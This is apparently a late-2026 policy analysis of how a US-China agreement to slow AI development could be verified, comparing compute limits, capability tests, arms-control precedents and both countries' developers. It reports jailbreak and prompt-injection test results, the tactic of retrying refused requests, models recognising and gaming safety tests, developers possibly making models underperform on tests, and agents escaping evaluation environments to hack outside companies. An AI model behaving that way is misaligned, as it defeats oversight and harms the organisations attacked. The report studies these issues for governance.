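The governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to divide it by six each time to keep the same capability out of reach. After two years the rule would cover runs on 900 chips, and many companies and universities with no interest in frontier models could need an inspection. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how Anthropic tried to avoid this in a framework for American regulation published in June 2026. Its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review the criteria annually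 and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability. The financial test is sensible for companies that publish accounts, but a government project could hide both its spending and its chips.

Sampling would still work well on a country's declared chips. Suppose a banned run is using 5,400 of 100,000 chips, and inspectors can read the records of 50 chosen at random. The chance that none of the 50 is part of the run is 0.946^50, or about 6%, so the inspectors catch the run 94% of the time. If the run uses only 900 chips, they catch it 36% of the time, barely above the one chance in three that the earlier example required. Checking 300 chips instead of 50 would raise the detection rate to 93%.

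Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, because inspectors never sample them. If inspectors can account for 97% of a million chips, the missing 30,000 are almost enough for the original run. A year later, they are enough for five runs of the same capability. To rule out a single run by then, inspectors would have to account for about 99.5% of the stock, and a year after that, 99.9%. Smuggling makes such accuracy doubtful in China, and companies everywhere resell, break and lose equipment.

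The efficiency gains would weaken a limit on a country's total computing power less, because researchers also need that power for the experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on new data centres would slow those experiments whichever run they belonged to, and satellites could detect construction that breached it. But existing chips would become more productive every year, so the cap would slow progress without stopping it. It would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI. And if both countries froze their capacity, the United States would keep an enormous advantage in chips, which would give Beijing a strong reason to refuse.

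### What a limit on capability would need

A rule could instead forbid models that can do certain dangerous things, however little computing power they took to train. It would remain effective as algorithms improved, but the two countries would have to agree on how to measure a model's abilities.

Public tests don't stay useful long enough to base a limit on them. When researchers published MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. By 2025, a newer model had reached 90.2%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. If the governments had set their limit at 95%, no model could have exceeded it without cheating.

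Combining many tests helps. The research organisation Epoch AI uses item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations, to place models on one scale. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more point of ability raises the chance to about 73%. Harder tests can replace easy ones without breaking the scale, as long as enough models have taken both.

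According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method using data on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because too few tests connect the internal and public data. If two American organisations can produce different scales with the same method, Washington and Beijing would need to agree on the tests as well as the formula.

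They would also have to keep the questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on published ones. Under a capability limit, though, a developer would want its model to do badly. It could hold back the tools that make the model effective, or train it to fail on certain subjects. Inspectors would need access to the model itself and time to bring out abilities the developer wanted to hide. They would also need that access during training, because a test of the finished model would come after the developer had crossed the limit.

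Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill their expected role in such rules. Evaluation methods have improved since then, but the models have also become more capable. On a September 2026 episode of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the term "pacing" to "pause".

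A limit on particular abilities would be easier to test than a limit on overall capability. For example, inspectors could give a model a research task that takes a skilled person two weeks and see whether it can finish it without help. If it did, the developer would have to wait before using it to build another model. The result would still depend on which tasks the two governments chose, but they could discuss those tasks without revealing how either country trains its models.

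### What Cold War negotiators could count

Amodei offers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. Sinha objects that satellites can count the missiles that SALT capped, but nobody can count a rate of self-improvement. The 1972 agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, such as underground silos and submarine tubes. Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each checked the other by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately conceal their launchers from them.

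Even on those terms, SALT was an imperfect success, because it froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried. The United States was already putting three warheads on its Minuteman III missile, and the Soviet Union soon deployed multiple-warhead missiles of its own, so both arsenals grew without new silos. A computing threshold has the same weakness, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems without crossing it.

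The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, partly addressed the problem of verification with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted towards a cap on multiple-warhead missiles, even if it carried only one. An AI agreement could similarly count every data centre above a certain size as a training site unless its owner let inspectors confirm otherwise. Owners would then have to prove that their data centres weren't used for training, which many cloud companies would resist.

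American and Soviet negotiators originally wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. In 1963 the two governments therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground for decades. A limit on large new data centres would be the closest equivalent for AI. Both countries could check it by satellite, but research on better algorithms would continue undetected.

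The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed on-site inspection. Americans spent thirteen years at the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, checking any vehicle large enough to hide a banned missile. A similar arrangement might work at advanced chip plants, which are also few and very large. But inspectors would have to check much smaller vehicles, because a missile fills a railway car and a van could hold enough chips for a serious training run. Inspections at the plants would also miss the millions of chips that have already left.

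Algorithms resemble biological weapons more than missiles. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist can carry the knowledge in their head. The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. Someone like Pasechnik might be the most likely to reveal a hidden advance in AI research, and the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues include among their six methods could lead such a person to come forward sooner. But the two countries are less than a year apart, so even a warning after six months might come too late.

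## How Chinese developers handle safety, and who can make them comply

A small number of Chinese companies would have to implement any limit that Washington and Beijing agreed on. These companies have already made safety promises, and Chinese regulators have power over them, though much more over public launches than over training.

### What the developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), they promised to set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

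Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the text closely follows the pledges mostly Western developers had made in Seoul that May. The Chinese signatories also promised suitable safeguards for open-source projects. But their commitments contain no red lines. If a developer's tests show that a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen, the commitments don't specify how much help is too much. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was no longer cracking down on technology companies.

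The commitments are voluntary, but they have official backing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and the AI Industry Alliance, which the same ministry guides, organised them. In 2019 and 2020 the Alliance's working groups made recommendations that later became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The pledges that companies sign with the Alliance may likewise become legal requirements.

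DeepSeek was missing when the Alliance restated the commitments in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Its absence doesn't necessarily mean it had withdrawn. The July text was apparently a plan for further work, and DeepSeek was one of several companies that described that month how they had carried out the original commitments.

### What they test and what they publish

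Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China covers ten leading developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build products. Only five of them published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times. The standard is low, since a company that released ten models and published results for one would count among the five. The other five may have tested their models privately, and they probably tested something, because Chinese law requires a security assessment before many public launches.

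The same report also gives a rise of roughly 60% in Chinese papers on frontier safety. That is weaker evidence about the companies, because universities write papers too, and a developer can publish good research without applying it to its own products.

Some developers have done more on safety since the summer. In September and October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Earlier, in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

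In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, four specialists who assessed China's AI industry around the Shanghai conference in July describe companies that treat safety mainly as compliance (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They explain that regulators concentrate on content and that developers have few chips to spare for other tests. A company in that position will carefully check whether its chatbot gives forbidden answers about politics, but it has less reason to spend a week finding out whether an agent would try to leave its test environment.

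CAICT runs its own tests. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek, and it has found serious risks in Chinese models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It withheld most of the names. A later CAICT report concluded that most of the coding models it had tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Anonymous results can help regulators and the companies concerned, but customers can't use them to choose a safer model, so developers don't lose business for being careless.

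CAICT has since added frontier risks to its tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, had also set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. That would be difficult while the results are reported without identifying the model tested.

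### What foreign testers have found

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can run the models on their own computers without asking permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran three DeepSeek models this way in 2025 and compared them with four American ones.

When testers combined plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST also found that agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, diverted agents sent phishing emails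 and stole passwords.

A Chinese official could reasonably be wary of the source. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". But a gap of 94% to 8% is too large for presentation to explain, and anyone who downloads the model can repeat the test. A larger problem is that the models are now old. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it measured capability and cost but not resistance to misuse, so the test doesn't show whether DeepSeek has closed the safety gap.

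CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had matched models only two months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on a published mathematics contest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

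CAISI also placed the models on a common scale, where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

The choice of tests matters to the talks because many Americans think they can slow down only as far as their lead allows. A two-month lead would leave almost no room to slow down. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that even a larger measured lead may not reassure them. Evaluations have shown Chinese models behind for the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up, and nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Some evidence does suggest that the gap is narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open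 Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer figure is based on two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The British and American government institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main exercise was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases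 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of either test. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results don't show how the two countries' safeguards compare.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 65% after ten attempts and about 90% after 22. The simulation had no defenders, though, and a real company might notice the first failure.

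Repeating a request also gets past refusals. When V4 Pro occasionally declined a cyber task, UK AISI's testers asked again. A model that refused 60% of the time would refuse five requests in a row only 8% of the time. Retrying is cheap, since a long attack run with V4 Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for an older Anthropic model that got further.

Tests of this kind may become less informative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months, Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognising a test to nearly matching American ones. While working through one scenario, V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an inspection that both governments had agreed on.

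### Chips, money and wide use

Two contributors to the American website Lawfare reported that almost every AI researcher they met in China complained of too little computing power. The shortage slows development of the most dangerous models, but it also means that safety work uses a larger share of a developer's computing power. Suppose thorough testing takes 500 chips for a month. That is 0.5% of capacity for a developer with 100,000 chips and 5% for one with 10,000, and the smaller developer is also the one trying to catch up. By late November, Ahmed (2026) thought in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

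Chinese developers are also short of money. In May Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading Chinese companies on the stock market at about $20 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology companies, told The Indian Express that this pressure can speed companies up or slow them down. A company whose investors want growth will release products sooner, but one that can't pay for enough computing power may have to postpone its next training run.

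These shortages help explain why Chinese companies give away models that are expensive to build. A developer with few chips can't serve customers worldwide, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. In 2025 developers based 63% of all newly adapted models on Chinese ones, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Moonshot's K3 performs almost as well as the best models and is much cheaper than the leading American ones. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes such advantages as a foundation of China's AI diplomacy.

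In a joint congressional report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a strategy to make other countries dependent on China, supported by state policy and capital, and said that the stage of making money from it had begun. The report compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Beijing gains from the models' popularity, but a company with few chips and strong rivals would have good reason to publish its weights even without a government strategy.

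Chinese executives have said less in public about catastrophic risk than their American counterparts. The best-known statement comes from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who spoke to reporters in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, three days before the New York talks. He said American developers have so much computing power that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* quoted him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too. Commentators have taken him to mean that Chinese models are too weak to be dangerous, but his words were more tentative than that.

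Xu's suggestion would have developers reach the danger before they prepare for it, though he may be right that people take a danger more seriously once they have seen it. His company, Huawei, is China's main supplier of AI computing equipment and profits when developers speed up. He also said it could not make enough to meet demand. Chinese developers could already see some of the risks when Xu spoke. K3 had broken through a simulated company network on its own, and Concordia AI had reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

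### The dispute over copying

American officials say some of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of doing this in "industrial-scale campaigns", according to the Los Angeles Times, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it.

The accusations became more specific in July, after Moonshot launched K3. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for covertly copying American models on a large scale. Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts companies' access to American technology, "will be on the table", Lawfare reported. Two months later, Bessent met He Lifeng to discuss AI safety.

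In November the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. It also said that American firms were helping to supply Chinese companies with training data, a problem Washington could address domestically.

Beijing calls the accusation groundless but has replied only in general terms. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry in September about Amodei's essay in favour of restricting unauthorised distillation, the spokesman said that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Indian Express. He responded to the tone of the American complaint but did not address what Moonshot did.

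It is hard to say how much the copying contributes, because CAISI's tests measure what a model can do, not how it was developed. V4 Pro would score the same whether DeepSeek had learned a method from its own experiments or from another company's model. The answer affects safety because distillation can pass on skill without the original developer's precautions. A model trained on thousands of another model's good answers about software learns to write software. But distillation doesn't copy the filters that an American company runs outside its model, so the copying developer has to build its own or go without.

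How much Chinese developers depend on copying American models also affects the talks. If they depend on it heavily, American companies can slow them down by closing accounts, and Washington has less need to bargain for restraint. Otherwise, a crackdown will annoy Beijing without slowing Chinese developers much.

### What the rules require before a launch

China's main binding rules on general-purpose models are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. Zhao explained to The Indian Express that most duties depend on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Before launch, the company may have to pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

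The rules also cover how a company handles its training data and how its workers annotate it. Regulators may inspect the data and the algorithms, so they can examine how a model was developed, but they usually do so because a company wants to offer the model to the public.

| What the developer does | What the Interim Measures allow regulators to do |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and uses it only for its own research | Very little |
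| Offers it to the public in mainland China | Require a filing and a security assessment, and inspect training data and algorithms |
| Offers it only to customers abroad | Very little |
| Publishes the weights | Possibly nothing, because publication may not count as a service |

The first row matters most for the limits on the pace of development that Amodei and others propose, because a Chinese developer could use a new model to speed up its own research for months before it had to file anything.

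The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, addresses part of that gap because it covers self-improving models and safety checks during training. But its advice is not legally binding, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to stay inside a laboratory and watch.

The officials behind it do seem to take the subject seriously. In September TC260 wrote that AI had "demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence, has reason to look for such signals, but the quoted words are TC260's.

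Guidance can also become binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment thought an earlier version of the framework might preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and China is now drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, The Standard reported. But the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to write new binding law since its rules on generative AI. It has preferred to keep its influence by updating the framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A framework is quicker to revise than a law, and it lets developers move fast until officials decide otherwise.

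### Whether Beijing could order a halt

Beijing's power over companies goes well beyond the Interim Measures. In November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange halted the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York. Didi could not sign up new users for a year and a half. Neither company fought the decision in court.

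Officials have used this power on AI products as well. A recent regulation forbids companies to offer children virtual partners or family members. But Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points out that the final text dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to carry out on a large scale. Chinese developers can apparently persuade the state to require less of them, even though they can't openly defy it.

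Beijing could almost certainly stop a named company from launching a model, and could probably order it to stop training one. Officials could cut off the power to a data centre in China within hours, though that would not stop a training run on chips rented in Malaysia. They would have difficulty knowing when to give an order, because regulators often look closely at a model only when its launch is near. Companies would obey an order but might not volunteer the information that would prompt one.

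Beijing would also have to want a halt, which would hold back the companies it has spent years helping to catch up. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and the state set up an $8.2 billion AI investment fund, according to Singer.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When the authorities removed Didi's app, the company still ran the servers the app needed. But people can run a published model without its developer's help, and UK AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily remove a trained refusal. Suppose people have downloaded 20,000 copies by the time Beijing orders a recall, and 95% of those copies are then deleted. A criminal could still use any one of the remaining 1,000.

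A ban is somewhat easier to enforce on a very large model, because few people own the hardware to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as ten of Nvidia's H200 chips hold. Most users would have to rent that hardware, and the companies renting it out could refuse to run a banned model. But those companies would have to know what their customers were running, and smaller models tend to acquire the same abilities later.

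Chinese officials know that open-weight models carry risks. In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that as Chinese models approach the frontier, open releases could spread powerful abilities beyond Beijing's control. By late October China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight release. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may also introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks of open models against their strategic benefits.

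A contributor to DigiChina could not tell whether these restrictions came from concern about safety or from fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad. The models Beijing held back would show which motive it had. Officials worried about leaks would protect the methods that give Chinese companies an advantage, while those worried about safety would hold back a model that was good at cyberattacks even if foreigners could learn nothing from it.

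So far, Chinese officials have let developers openly release their most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. They may have been right, since all three were behind the best American models, but the same judgement will be harder to defend as the models improve. The Lawfare contributors suspect that neither government will want everyone to have a powerful hacking tool, which they think could become possible within months.

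Open weights make an agreement easier to check, because American inspectors can test a published model without Beijing's permission. They also make it harder to enforce, because once a model is published, it's too late to do anything about what inspectors find. An agreement would therefore have to apply before publication, when only the developer has the weights.

The release of K3 shows how short that period can be. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their results on 23 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights. If the two governments required 60 days between opening a model to users and publishing its weights, testers would have time to find problems and Moonshot would have time to fix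 them. China's commerce ministry would be a natural place to raise the idea, because it has already discussed foreign access with the companies and speaks for Beijing on the AI dialogue. But 60 days is a long time for a developer that attracts customers mainly by letting them download its latest model.

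## How American and European developers handle safety, and how the two groups compare

Most of the leading American developers keep their model weights private, so a 60-day wait before publishing weights would have little effect on them. A rule on training or internal use would affect them much more. The closest they have had to such a rule is their own promises to pause if a model became too dangerous, and several of them weakened those promises in 2026.

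### The promises to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Suppose tests in March showed that the next model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company's filters wouldn't be ready until June. The original policy would have required Anthropic to stop work on that model until June, even if OpenAI was about to release a rival.

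Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

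Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company revised it three more times by the end of May.

Anthropic's argument matches the earlier example, in which a company that slows down alone gets the worst score. A promise to pause if rivals also pause could be worth something, because rivals could then expect the company to match their restraint. But the promise has to specify what rivals must do and how the company will find out whether they have done it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the leading companies' calls for a joint pause don't define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

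The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and its leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. xAI has published a policy with risk thresholds, but it names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses one. Mistral, a French company and Europe's leading developer, has published no such policy. Its head, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and thinks some large companies use them to lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals.

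Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Voluntary policies still served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. Chinese industry pledges have also contributed to regulation.

### Pausing without a promise

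OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, though no agreement required it to. In August, a month after revealing that its agents had hacked outside companies, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

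Three days into the second pause, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, thinks his statement undercuts the industry's usual argument that it can't escape the race.

OpenAI's two pauses only partly undercut the argument. They lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of the company's training. A developer with a lead of a few months can pause that long and stay ahead, but supporters of a slowdown want much more time. OpenAI also had other reasons to stop, since customers and courts might punish a company whose agents kept escaping. It stopped only after the damage was done, though the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's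 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models left an evaluation environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

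The companies may not have had to report such events. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in the spring that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody, its developer might therefore not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. An incident channel to Beijing would need reports of these smaller events.

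### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's state visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

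Each signatory promised four layers of control over its frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

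The accord's first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also includes controls to ensure that models do "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These controls apply during training, a stage that most government rules don't cover.

The text set no dates, so officials and the companies met on 3 December to agree on some. CNA (2026) reported that the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

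Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and each company hires its own auditor. Sinha made the same complaint about how evaluators would be hired in Amodei's plan. Basu reported that David Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

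The accord's value for the talks with China is also limited so far. It gives Bessent an answer to Yuyuan Tantian's demand for proof that American companies follow the same rules, but a Chinese official could reply that the companies can withdraw from it. That reply would be weaker if all five American developers met the January dates and published their auditors' conclusions.

### Money, and China as a reason to hurry

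American developers have far more money than Chinese ones, but they also have more investors to satisfy. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, more than the leading listed Chinese developers were worth in May.

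The delay could mean that OpenAI's leaders put safety first, or that they didn't want to sell shares just after a summer of hacking incidents. Either way, the company had to persuade investors that it would remain a leading AI developer.

The companies have often cited competition from China to argue that Washington should not hold them back. Transformer traces this argument through a decade of lobbying. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

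AI companies and their investors came to use the race with China as a regular argument against safety laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. The same year OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for a national AI plan and cited China in support of every proposal, including faster approval of data centres and looser copyright rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz then launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which had raised over $125 million by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

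American companies have cited competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites it when asking for tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Their disagreement suggests that the Chinese threat alone doesn't settle what Washington should do, though it doesn't prove that either company is insincere.

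In public, the companies tend to defend their lobbying on other grounds. OpenAI told California's governor that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and Meta has also warned about conflicting state laws. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company itself does not give money directly to any political fund of this kind. Some companies also lobby for regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and it and OpenAI both endorsed an Illinois safety bill in 2026. A trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed the bill.

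Transformer discloses its own interests in the subject. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI, and the article draws on a paper that the article's author and editor helped to write. The lobbying it describes is well documented, but the effect is harder to establish because American officials had their own reasons to worry about China and might have chosen a similar policy anyway. The White House's 2025 plan did adopt the companies' language, stating that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* noted.

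This language had an effect in China too. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the plan appeared. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her group that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### What Washington and Brussels can force a developer to do

In his first week back in office, in January 2025, Trump told officials to end Biden's measures on advanced models. He partly reversed himself on 2 June 2026 with an order that set up voluntary testing. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. In return, the companies get protection for their intellectual property.

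Ten days after that order, the government showed that it could also compel a developer. The Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, days after the company released one of them, Fable 5, to the public. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that the department lifted the ban on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

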